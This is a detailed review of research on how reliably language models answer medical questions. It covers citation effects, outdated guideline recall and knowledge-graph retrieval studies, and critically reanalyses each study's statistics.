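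Models have more room to improve on HealthBench Professional. Doctors who were trying to make models fail wrote about a third of its cases, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations. In spring 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 60.5, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*. The software around a model can therefore add about as much as a new generation of the model does.

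These averages hide the questions on which a model's memory is unreliable. Two kinds stand out in the research: those about findings that few people have written about, and those whose answers have changed.

### Findings that few papers cite

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions from 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews that follow a strict common method. GPT-4o turned each abstract into a question with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". Given only the question, GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly and GPT-4o-mini 60.3%.

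The models were more accurate on reviews that other papers had cited more often. GPT-5 got 59.1% of questions right for the least-cited reviews and 79.1% for the most-cited. GPT-4o-mini scored about 50% for reviews with under 10 citations and almost 80% for those with over 100. Wang and Chen report roughly 30% higher odds of a correct answer for each doubling of citations.

The true figure may be nearer 20%. The body of the paper gives an odds ratio of 1.34 for each unit of log(1 + citations). If this is the natural logarithm, one unit means 2.7 times as many citations, and a doubling raises the odds by

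1.34^(ln 2) = 1.34^0.693 ≈ 1.22

or 22%. The accuracy figures fit this better. Suppose a typical review in the lowest group has 5 citations and one in the highest has 150, which is about five doublings. At 22% each, the odds would grow 2.7-fold, and at 30% they would grow 3.7-fold. The actual rise from 59.1% to 79.1% is a 2.6-fold increase in the odds.

Either way the effect is large, and the age of the review doesn't explain it. Accuracy did not rise steadily with age, although it dipped slightly for reviews from 2025. The likely reason is that later papers, guidelines, textbooks and news articles repeat the conclusions of heavily cited reviews, which gives the model more chances to learn them. A review that nobody discusses may appear in the training text only once. But reviews with a clear positive result may both attract more citations and be easier to guess, which could also explain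 the link.

A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 60.6% on this test, slightly better than GPT-4o-mini, because "yes" was the correct answer to 5,167 of the 8,530 questions. GPT-5 recognised 76% of the "yes" cases, 65% of the "no" cases and only 37% of those where the review had found no adequate evidence. When it answered "no evidence", it was right 30% of the time. A clinician who asks about a little-studied treatment will often get a confident answer when the correct one is that nobody knows. Errors in the answer key are a smaller problem, since Wang and Chen checked 100 questions by hand and found 86 fully consistent with their abstracts and 6 partly correct.

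GPT-5's score also varied by medical field, from 52.1% on health and safety at work to 74.6% on tobacco, drugs and alcohol. Scores were not higher in fields with more Cochrane reviews, so the volume of research in a field seems to matter less than how well known a particular finding is.

The same models did far better on guideline recommendations. GPT-4o-mini scored 94.0% on 2,581 structured recommendations from the American Heart Association, but 56.3% on questions from 289 prose guidelines published by US professional societies and insurers. Structure is only one possible reason for the gap. For the heart recommendations, the model read each recommendation and judged whether evidence supported it, and published recommendations usually have some support. The prose questions asked whether a treatment works in a particular group of patients, which is harder to answer from the wording alone.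 Heart guidelines are also among the most widely quoted in medicine, which may have helped.

GPT-4o-mini's errors on the heart recommendations were mostly on weak ones. It got 115 recommendations wrong in class 2b, the association's weakest positive grade, and only three wrong among those based on the best evidence. On the prose questions, it got only 31.6% right when the correct answer was "no". Wang and Chen attribute this to double negatives and complex phrasing in the guidelines. But in the baseline test the model was given only the question, without the guideline text, so a tendency to answer "yes" seems a better explanation.

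Wang and Chen tested whether documents could fill such gaps by taking 500 questions that GPT-5 had answered wrongly and asking them again with abstracts in the prompt. Given the abstract of the right review (an oracle condition), GPT-5 corrected 79% of its answers. Given the three most relevant other abstracts from a PubMed search, it corrected 23%. It also corrected 10% when given random abstracts, which is about what it would gain from simply answering again, so the search may account for only 13 of the 23 percentage points. Wang and Chen then estimated GPT-5's overall accuracy with search at 75.2%. This estimate assumes that extra text never makes a correct answer wrong, but the experiments by Kim and by Nourbakhsh suggest that it sometimes would.

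### Recommendations that have changed

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested what models remember when a guideline has more than one version. They gathered successive editions of guidelines from PubMed Central, had a language model find recommendations that had changed, and had a second model check the changes. This gave 721 multiple-choice questions, each naming the guideline's issuing body and year. The options are the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know".

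GPT-5 picked the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the superseded one 15.1% and one of the two wrong alternatives 2.9%, so about five in six of its wrong picks were the old recommendation. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B made more errors, picking the old recommendation 25.3% of the time and a wrong alternative 14.0%. A strong model's errors are harder to spot because they are mostly recommendations that were correct a few years ago and that many clinicians will remember. GPT-4o picked the old recommendation in only 7.6% of cases, but it answered "I don't know" in 36.7% and was right in only 45.0%.

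Developers usually give a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, starting well before the cutoff. They suggest that training text contains more discussion of older guidelines, which would fit the effect of citations in Wang and Chen's results. Closed-book answering is therefore a poor choice for a guideline from the year before the cutoff, even though the guideline was probably in the training text.

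Models were even worse at recalling what guidelines used to recommend. On questions about the earlier edition's recommendation, their accuracy was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current one. This matters when reviewing old records. A doctor who withheld an SGLT2 inhibitor in 2021 from a patient with an eGFR of 25 was following the KDIGO guideline of the time, which set the minimum at 30. A model that applied today's minimum of 20 would wrongly call that decision a mistake.

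The team then asked about each year from 2000 to 2026 to see whether a model switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time. GPT-5 did so for 3.6% of the guidelines and gave inconsistent answers across the years for 78.2%. Judging from the percentages, the sample was only 55 guidelines, so 3.6% is two. The test is also strict, because a model has to give 54 sensible answers (two statements for each of 27 years) to avoid a bad classification. Even so, the result suggests that the models are poor at identifying when a recommendation applied.

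Search tools helped less than one might expect. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two systems that look up papers, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The baselines are higher than in the first experiment, where GPT-5 scored 70.7%, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

| Model and tool | Current recommendation | Earlier recommendation |
|---|---|---|
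| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

In one failure the team examined, the search found the right guideline, but a web search added documents that conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly.

### When the revision is in the prompt

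Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested models without a search step in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026). They used GPT-5 to extract 1,709 changed recommendations from 308 pairs of editions in the guideline histories that Guan's team had collected. In the closed-book condition, a model receives only the clinical topic. In the prior-only condition, it also receives the old recommendation and its year. In the full-evidence condition, it receives the old recommendation and the relevant text of the new guideline, and the prompt tells it to update the recommendation.

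Their main scores come from the full-evidence condition. GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the change (recognition), whether it agreed clinically with the new guideline, and whether it included every clinically important part of the revision (full incorporation). For example, KDIGO lowered the SGLT2 threshold from 30 to 20. An answer that these drugs now suit patients with poorer kidney function would count as recognising the change, but full incorporation also requires the number 20 and the patients it applies to. The table shows four of the 14 models.

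| Model | Recognised the change (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Fully incorporated it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, still made a clinically wrong recommendation in about one case in twelve when given the new guideline text. This is consistent with the Google study, where about 14% of answers fell short of new guidance even with the updated monograph.

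Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's common failures were small omissions, missing conditions that change who should get the treatment, the wrong strength of recommendation, partial updates and the wrong patient group. Far fewer answers kept superseded advice (5.9%) or combined incompatible parts of the old and new recommendations (4.5%). The model fully incorporated updates least often (41.1%) where the new guideline had replaced one recommendation with another, although there were only 73 such cases. It also fully incorporated longer recommendations less often.

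The strict standard exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation and the grader marked answers down for omissions. Two surgeons reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision, of which 83 were still clinically correct and 61 were not. The sample deliberately included extra cases of the harder kinds, so these proportions don't apply to the whole set. GPT-5 also extracted the changes, verified them and graded the answers, but the surgeons' results and a second grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar gap between recognition and full incorporation.

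### Why old advice survives

A language model chooses each word using both the prompt and the patterns it learned in training. If the training text has ten years of papers that recommend a threshold of 30 and one year that recommends 20, the pattern for 30 is stronger. A passage in the prompt with the new number usually outweighs that pattern, so answers based on the new text are mostly right. But the old pattern can still affect parts of the answer that the passage doesn't state, such as which patients qualify or how firmly to recommend a drug.

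How often Qwen3-4B kept outdated content depended on the kind of revision. It did so in 10.7% of answers where only the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, in 10.6% where the guideline had widened the group of eligible patients, and in 3.0% where the recommendation was entirely new. A new recommendation replaces no earlier advice, so the model has little outdated content to repeat. When only one detail changes, most of the old sentence remains true, and the model has to replace the right word or number. New guidelines seldom state that the previous advice no longer applies.

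In the full-evidence condition, the old recommendation was also in the prompt, so a model could copy it from there rather than recall it from memory. The same thing happens in practice when a search returns two editions of a guideline. When Zeng and colleagues instructed Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation, outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, mixtures of old and new fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation of the new advice hardly changed (58.5% to 59.3%, within chance).

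Removing superseded editions from the search index would stop the model from copying them, but it would not remove outdated advice the model learned in training. The closed-book condition could show how much outdated advice comes from training, because a model answering without retrieval must rely on memory. Zeng and colleagues applied their detailed grading only to answers written with full evidence, so their failure rates combine errors from copying and from memory.

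## When does a knowledge graph add something the model lacks?

Models are least reliable on findings that few papers cite and on recommendations that have changed. A knowledge graph could fill these gaps if it contains the missing facts, but it could also repeat information the model already learned in training. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, who reran the HealthBench test of GPT-5.2, also tested graph search in June 2026. They compared questions whose answers were probably in a model's training data with questions whose answers could not have been.

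### Public facts and invented facts

The two researchers used PrimeKG for the public facts. Ahmed and colleagues describe it as combining 20 curated databases, with 4.05 million edges covering 17,080 diseases and no citation on any edge. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about graphs built from abstracts, such as MedKGent, which have different contents and different errors. Both researchers work for VaidhyaMegha, the company behind Samyama, the graph database they used for the tests.

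The researchers searched PrimeKG in two ways. A simple search found nodes with names similar to the question and returned their direct neighbours as triples. In the second, an agent (GPT-4.1) matched the question's terms to nodes, wrote a Cypher query, and corrected it up to twice if it failed or returned nothing. At first the agent made up entity names and none of its queries worked. After they restricted it to names in the graph and gave it examples, 82% of its queries returned results. Four OpenAI models then answered MedQA questions using the same retrieved facts. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

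| Answering model | No graph | Simple search | Query agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

The largest change was a loss of 3.4 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, so that loss is five questions, and a change of 0.7 points is one. In a second full run, no change exceeded 5.5 points. Noise of this size could hide a true gain of two or three points, but not a large one.

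Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the models already knew what PrimeKG contains. That is plausible for GPT-5.2, which got only 11 questions wrong without the graph. It is less convincing for GPT-4.1 nano, which got 43 wrong but answered only two more correctly with the agent. Another possible explanation is that PrimeKG lacks the information the questions require. MedQA questions often describe a patient and ask for the next step, and an edge between a drug and a disease may not settle that. The 82% figure counts queries that returned any result, whether or not it contained the answer.

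To test the models on facts they could not have read, the researchers generated a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms and wrote 150 multiple-choice questions about it. Without the graph, the four models scored between 21.3% and 23.3%, about what guessing among four options would give. With the query agent, they scored between 98.7% and 100%. Two more randomly generated versions of the graph gave similar results, and the average gain was 76.6 percentage points.

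A third test put 24 textbook pairs of disease and drug and 80 invented pairs in one graph. From memory, every model got all the textbook questions right and 22.5% to 32.5% of the questions about invented pairs. With the graph, every model scored 100% on both. A simple program that looked up the answer without a language model also scored 100%.

The design left little room for anything but these very clean results. The researchers expected models to know the textbook facts, and a model that already scores 100% cannot improve. Each invented question could be answered with a single lookup in the graph. The experiment therefore confirms that the search works and that models will use facts they have never seen, but it doesn't show how often real clinical questions depend on such facts. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet repeated the test on a hospital's private data.

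The benefit also isn't specific to graphs, since any source that contained the missing fact would have worked. In a further test, 40 invented facts appeared only in short source texts. Models scored 100% on 80 questions about these facts, both when they received the text itself and when an agent first moved the facts into a graph.

The null result on the best-known public graph is more believable because the company sells graph databases and had no reason to want it. The company's advice to use graphs for private and recent data deserves more caution, because it also encourages people to buy a graph database and is based on results with invented facts.

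### Thirteen drugs approved in 2026

Models can sometimes answer questions about recent facts correctly. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on 13 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. They asked which drug treats a given condition, with other recent drugs as the wrong options. The models answered about 84% of the questions correctly without any documents.

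Drug names follow international conventions, and their endings often reveal the drug's class. A model can guess that a drug ending in "-penem" is an antibiotic for a urinary infection, one ending in "-trelvir" is for COVID-19 and one ending in "-drostat" is for high blood pressure. A drug that contains copper is an easy guess for Menkes disease, in which the body fails to absorb copper properly. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, for a rare blood cancer. The models picked it in only one of 12 attempts, but a direct lookup in the graph found it. The models matched the new drug for achondroplasia about half the time and the one for Hunter syndrome 83% of the time, although neither name gives an obvious clue.

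The researchers therefore narrowed their rule, arguing that a graph helps when a fact is neither in the training data nor possible to infer. The evidence for the exception comes from one drug, and the questions only required matching a drug to a disease from a short list, which is much easier than stating how to prescribe it. The ending "-gliflozin" shows that dapagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, but a model couldn't infer from the name whether an eGFR of 25 rules the drug out.

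### Graphs from abstracts on diabetes and Alzheimer's disease

In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) tested three knowledge graphs built from paper abstracts. One covered type 2 diabetes, one covered Alzheimer's disease, and one came from papers that mention both.

The team searched PubMed for each topic and discarded abstracts shorter than 180 words. They ranked the rest by similarity to three word lists, on causes, disease traits and biomarkers, with extra credit for terms such as "Mendelian randomization" and "HbA1c", and built the graphs from the top 1,000. This ranking favours papers on disease mechanisms, so the graphs probably contain little about treatment. Software then merged different names for the same thing, split long sentences and extracted triples. Each triple was tagged with its paper, sentence and clause,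 which is more precise sourcing than MedKGent offers. The team kept only causal relations and tidied the remaining names by hand.

They then generated two sets of multiple-choice questions from the graphs. The first 100 questions came from the graph on both diseases and covered single links, pairs of direct causes, and missing words. The other 110 came from facts that the two single-disease graphs had in common, and also required a model to get the direction of cause and effect right. Seven models answered both sets, with no graph and with five choices of graph. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of these conditions.

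| Model | Both-disease set: no graph | Alzheimer's graph | Both-disease graph | Overlap set: no graph | Alzheimer's graph | Both-disease graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96 | 93 | 89 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 | 91 | 92 | 56 | 59 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91 | 82 | 84 | 43 | 50 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91 | 89 | 87 | 65 | 64 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 66 | 67 | 61 | 56 | 54 |
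| Mixtral-8x7B | 79 | 88 | 84 | 46 | 56 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 67 | 73 | 72 | 38 | 44 | 35 |

Writing the test questions from the graphs favours the graphs, so gains on the test are weak evidence that a graph helps. Every answer is in a graph, whereas the graphs would not cover some questions in a real clinic. The answer key also repeats any extraction error. If the software reversed a cause and its effect, the reversed version counts as correct, and a model that reads the graph can get credit for an answer that a well-informed model would know is false.

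The graphs often lowered accuracy, and these losses are harder to explain away than the gains. On the first question set, five of the seven models did worse with the graph that had supplied the questions. Only Mixtral and Mistral, which scored lowest from memory, did better. Averaged over both sets and all seven models, the Alzheimer's graph left accuracy unchanged, and the graph on both diseases lowered it by about four points. The team did not tune the search or its ranking, so poor retrieval may have caused some of the losses. Each figure averages three runs at different randomness settings on the same questions, so a difference of a few points may be chance, but Llama-3.1-8B's 17-point drop is too large to explain that way.

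The team recommends matching the graph's scope to that of the questions, but their data support this only loosely. On questions taken from the graph covering both diseases, four of the seven models did better with the Alzheimer's graph. The evidence better supports the broader advice to avoid irrelevant facts, since combining graphs also seldom helped.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions from memory and got 98% and 99% on the first set, which leaves a graph little to add. On the overlap set they got 70.0% and 62.7%. Volunteers without medical knowledge, who were told to guess, got 38% and 27%. The team did not give GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro a graph, so it is unknown whether one would have helped on the overlap set. Some of the difficulty came from the questions. The team classified 33 errors on this set, the same number that GPT-5 made. Nine reversed cause and effect, and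 three came from labels the question never defined, such as "FX protein".

### Graphs built for one specialty

Two graphs with a narrower clinical purpose gave larger gains. *EpiGraph* (2026) describes an epilepsy graph with 32,009 triples, drawn from 48,166 papers and seven clinical resources, including a seizure classification and treatment guidelines. A language model extracted most of the triples from full articles rather than abstracts.

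The system finds the entities mentioned in a question and scores the other nodes by how closely they connect to them. It then extracts a connected piece of the graph with at most 30 nodes and paths of up to four steps. It adds each triple to the prompt with the number of papers that support it. Six models answered three kinds of multiple-choice question. The table shows their accuracy in per cent without and with the graph.

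| Model | Questions from new papers | Choosing a drug by gene variant | Epilepsy questions from MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68 → 75 | 53 → 69 | 72 → 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 → 73 | 66 → 82 | 70 → 79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 → 68 | 58 → 74 | 65 → 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57 → 66 | 44 → 60 | 58 → 67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59 → 64 | 41 → 58 | 55 → 64 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 51 → 61 | 38 → 51 | 51 → 62 |
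| Average gain in points | 6.7 | 15.7 | 9.3 |

The questions from new papers are the fairest test, because the team wrote them from research published after the graph's cutoff. The paper reports a gain of 11.3 percentage points on them, but 11.3% is the relative improvement, and the absolute gain is 6.7 points.

The largest gains were in pharmacogenomics, the study of how genes affect the response to drugs. In one example, a patient with refractory seizures has a variant in the gene TSC2. The variant affects the mTOR signalling pathway, which everolimus acts on, so everolimus is a better choice than the common drug carbamazepine. The answer depends on a chain of facts, and longer paths through the graph helped more. GPT-4o scored 53.0% without the graph, 58.7% with paths of up to two steps and 69.0% with paths of up to four.

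The 151 gene questions came from the published rules of two expert bodies, CPIC and the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE). The graph also drew on the ILAE's classification, so some of the gain may come from overlap between the graph and the answer key. The 9-point gain on the MedQA questions, which contrasts with PrimeKG's null result, calls for similar caution. The team removed any question that the ILAE or CPIC guidelines could not settle, which left the kind of question their graph suits.

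*EpiGraph* also reports better drug safety, but the published numbers look wrong. All 12 safety scores for the MedQA questions are identical to the 12 word-overlap scores for a different task, so one column was probably copied by mistake. Three of the four small models tested improved only slightly at writing reports of brain-wave recordings.

The other specialist graph covers Chinese patent medicines (ready-made traditional remedies) for children with influenza. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, built it from the full text of 142 publications, 113 of them randomised trials. The graph has 3,211 nodes and includes doses, contraindications and side effects, which MedKGent's triples omit. People checked every extracted fact against its source. To avoid faulty queries, the system picks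 a prewritten Cypher template, and the language model only fills in the entities.

DeepSeek-Flash answered 80 questions with and without the graph. Three specialists, who did not know which version had written each answer, rated its average accuracy at 2.02 out of 5 without the graph and 3.05 with it. Completeness rose from 2.42 to 3.11. Among the 78 questions whose answers they could classify in both conditions, 11 answers contained an unsupported fact without the graph and none did with it.

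Some of this gain came from the design of the test. The questions were drawn from the publications in the graph, and 20 of them asked about the source of the evidence, which a model without documents can hardly know. An average gain of 1.02 points over 80 questions is about 82 points in total. Those 20 questions could contribute up to 100 points, so they could in principle explain the whole gain. The model with the graph was also told to answer only from retrieved facts and to admit when they were insufficient. That instruction alone could have removed many unsupported statements, but the team did not test it separately. The scores measure agreement with the literature on these remedies, not whether the remedies work.

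### When the model knows part of the answer

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested only the extremes of model knowledge, and say that a test of intermediate levels is still missing. Most of a model's medical knowledge probably lies between those extremes. Outside medicine, *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts about obscure subjects, 29% for moderately known ones and 39% for well-known ones. At every level, about three-quarters or more of what it stated was correct.

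The epilepsy results also show that a graph can help where the model already has some knowledge. On the gene questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 66% from memory, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and gained 16 points with the graph. Mistral Small started at 38% and gained 13. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model gained over three points on one set of research questions and five on another. Its graph came from the UMLS, a US collection that links over 200 medical vocabularies.

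Ahmed and colleagues tested this more directly with a graph, built from about 2.4 million abstracts and 43,000 full papers, that records the age at which each sign of a disease appears. From memory, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini correctly answered 76% to 86% of 147 questions about age of onset. The team then looked only at the questions each model had missed. With the graph, Claude corrected 60% of its errors, DeepSeek 65% and GPT-4o mini 47%.

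These rates overstate how useful the graph was. Without retrieval, the three models got 89 of 441 answers wrong, and the graph corrected 50 of those. If it had made no right answers wrong, accuracy would have risen from 79.8% to 91.2%. It rose only to 82.1%, so about 40 right answers must have become wrong. Claude gained 19 correct answers (12.9 points), so the other two models together got nine fewer answers right with the graph than from memory.

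With PrimeKG, the model corrected 40 of the same 89 errors, although PrimeKG contains no ages of onset and so cannot have supplied the missing fact. Many of these corrections probably came from related clues or from the model answering again. The model corrected ten more errors with the specialised graph, a difference that could be due to chance.

A model's measured knowledge also depends on how its answers are marked. GPT-4o mini got none right on a small sample of the same kind of question when it had to state a precise age range, but it got 77% right from memory on the full set, which was marked with a different rubric.

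A graph may also help by organising evidence that the model already has. *MedJudgeRAG* (2026) tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with answering from memory, plain retrieval lowered MedQA accuracy by 2.0 points for Mistral and 10.8 for Llama. With the same documents, a method that uses a small graph to judge the evidence for each answer option raised both models above their scores from memory. The graph added no new source, so the gain came from better use of the retrieved text. Training the model to judge evidence may have contributed more than the graph itself, because Llama did better when it skipped writing out the graph before reasoning.

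### Findings that text search buries

An older argument for graphs concerns the search rather than the model's memory. In 2024, Delile, Mukherjee and colleagues pointed out in *Graph-Based Retriever Captures the Long Tail of Biomedical Knowledge* that popular topics crowd out rare ones in a similarity search. For example, more than 84,000 articles on cancer mention the drug target EGFR, so a search for drug targets could return only sentences about a few well-known ones.

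To fix this, they used a graph as an index to the text. They split 86,166 articles, sampled from PubMed, into sentences and linked each sentence to the genes, diseases and drugs it mentions. For a question about a disease, the system cycles through the linked entities, so it draws on a little-studied gene as often as a well-known one. It takes sentences from papers that are recent, heavily cited or both.

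One retrieval test covered the known drug targets of eight diseases. In the first 250 sentences retrieved, the graph method found nearly 43% of the relevant documents and similarity search found 17%. A combination of the two did best, and at 50 sentences it had about twice the recall and precision of the graph method alone. Beyond 1,000 sentences, similarity search overtook the graph method because it could reach text that the graph had not indexed.

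The test suited the graph method, because a document counted as relevant if experts had linked it to both the disease and a gene, and the graph indexed text by diseases and genes. The embedding model was also an early one. Delile and colleagues did not test whether the answers improved. The extra documents would have included much irrelevant text, since the graph method's precision never exceeded about 12%.

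Embedding search can fail on the same rare topics as the language model because, according to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), it works best for entities that were common in its own training data. Graphs can also have little information on these topics. *EpiGraph* probably under-represents syndromes with fewer than five supporting papers, because its extraction needs repeated mentions to produce reliable triples.

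### Traceability and cost

A graph may let a reader check an answer even when it leaves accuracy unchanged. Ahmed and colleagues attach a PubMed number to every triple and a supporting quotation to 99.9% of them. In a blinded comparison on 35 cases, a senior neurologist rated their approach 1.64 points more verifiable than plain GPT-4.1 on a five-point scale. That study covered three pairs of neuromuscular diseases and used a simpler version of the extraction.

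All five physicians who tried Li and colleagues' influenza system reported finding the cited publication, and four reported finding the exact passage. Nobody checked whether the passages supported the answers. Traceability depends on how the graph was built. PrimeKG has no citations on its edges, so an answer based on it is only a little easier to check than one from the model's memory.

A graph can also contain a model's own knowledge. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) had a model add missing facts to a graph of industrial equipment and label them "LLM-derived". Without that label, a later user could mistake model memory for recorded data. Using the graph also helped GPT-4 complete more maintenance tasks, because the database did the counting and matching. GPT-4 completed 65% of 139 tasks when it worked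 through documents and 82% to 83% when it wrote graph queries. Questions that require counting and matching are common in hospital records but rare in medical exams.

Graphs can also reduce the number of model calls per question. In the test with 40 invented facts and 80 questions, text retrieval needed a call for every question. The graph method needed 40 calls to store the facts, and a program answered the remaining questions by lookup. This halves the number of calls when there are two questions per fact, and would cut it by 90% with ten.

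Few medical assistants would save that much, because a program can match a stored fact to one of four options, but a patient's question needs a model to interpret it and write a reply. The influenza system calls DeepSeek-Flash for both steps, so it makes two calls per question, while the model alone makes one. Building the graph also takes computation and labor. MedKGent used about 500 million model runs, and the influenza graph required a manual check of 1,294 text units. If a dose is extracted wrongly, a lookup will repeat the error to every user until someone corrects it.

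## From the same text, does a graph or a set of passages answer better?

Most of the graph experiments described so far compared a graph with the model's memory. Isolating the effect of the storage format requires building the graph and the passages from the same documents.

### The Mayo Clinic comparison

*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, September 2026), from a Mayo Clinic team, compared three systems that answer questions from patients recovering from surgery. All three used the same collection of recovery instructions from plastic and reconstructive surgery, covering wounds, drains, medication, lifting and when to seek help. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote every answer, with instructions to use only the retrieved evidence.

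The passage system cut the instructions into chunks of up to 1,400 characters and gave the model the eight closest to the question. The graph system used rules to extract eight types of node, such as Symptom and Medication, and five relations, such as Managed_With and Requires_Escalation_To, from the same text. It matched the words of a question to nodes, followed links for up to two steps and gave the model up to 16 facts. The hybrid system ran both searches, used terms from the graph facts to search the passages again, and merged the results into ten pieces of evidence.

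The clinical team wrote 250 questions: 200 routine ones (ten in each of 20 categories), 20 describing possible emergencies that called for urgent help, and 30 off-topic ones, such as a question about the weather, that the system should decline. Three clinicians marked all 750 answers as right or wrong without knowing which system had written them, and the majority verdict was used. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.854, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows the number of correct answers and, in the last three rows, averages.

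| | Graph only | Passages only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 questions | 140 (56.0%) | 237 (94.8%) | 242 (96.8%) |
| 200 routine questions | 99 | 197 | 199 |
| 20 emergencies | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 off-topic questions | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 4.64 | 4.73 |
| Words per answer | 63 | 135 | 127 |
| Time per question | 6.7 s | 4.6 s | 10.7 s |

None of the systems is safe enough to handle emergencies alone. The passage system and the hybrid both mishandled a hot, swollen, painful leg, which can mean a blood clot, and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm.

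### Why the graph did so badly

Of the graph system's 110 errors, 108 were clinical questions that it failed to answer adequately. It declined to answer only 0.8% of questions, so most of these failures were wrong or incomplete answers. The system's reported precision of 98.2% doesn't measure how often its medical answers were right, although the team takes it to mean that the system was reliable when it did answer. The team counted every wrong clinical answer as a missed answer, so only a reply to an off-topic question could lower the precision.

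The graph system's results varied widely by topic. It got nine of ten questions right on pain management and eight of ten on alarm signs, sutures and help at home, but only two of ten on nausea and vomiting, sexual activity, and travel, and none on diet. Prabha and colleagues explain that the graph contained the necessary facts but that patients' wording often didn't match its labels. "Can I have a bath?" did not lead to the node for shower restrictions, and a question about an itchy scar did not lead to "wound pruritus". A better search could fix many of these retrieval misses. MedKGent, for example, looks for the nearest embedding when a name doesn't match. The Mayo team did not link their graph to a standard medical vocabulary, which would have supplied synonyms, and they describe the result as a lower bound for simple graphs of this kind.

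Mismatched words may not fully explain the graph system's lower accuracy. The system also followed links from its facts back to the source text and retrieved an average of 7.8 chunks per question, almost as many as the passage system, so the comparison was largely between two ways of choosing passages. Context recall, an automated estimate of how much of the reference answer the retrieved material supports, was 0.70 for the graph and 0.80 for passages. That gap seems too small to explain the 39-point difference in accuracy. Some of the loss probably occurred when the model wrote its answer, perhaps because it relied on the terse graph facts and neglected the text retrieved with them.

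### Why the hybrid's lead is inconclusive

The hybrid got five questions right that the passage system got wrong, and the passage system got none right that the hybrid got wrong. Three of the five were off-topic questions that the hybrid correctly declined. The team attributes refusals to a filter that runs before any search, so the graph probably didn't contribute to them. This leaves two of the 200 routine questions as evidence that the graph improved medical answers.

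The usual test for such paired results (McNemar's exact test) looks only at the questions on which the two systems differ. If they were equally good, each of the five would be a coin toss, and the probability that all five favour the same system is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The team made three pairwise comparisons, so it multiplied this p-value by three, which gives 0.19. Five out of five is the most lopsided result possible with five questions, but it still misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, which seven out of seven would have met. The test therefore shows neither that the hybrid is better nor that the two systems are equally good.

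The hybrid also discarded its own answer and copied the passage system's word for word in 112 of the 250 cases (44.8%). The team added this fallback so that the hybrid would rarely do worse than passages alone, which helps to explain why it lost no questions. They say it applied when the hybrid declined to answer and the passage system had a valid answer. If that was the only trigger, the hybrid would have left nearly half the questions unanswered without the fallback. The team did not test the hybrid without it.

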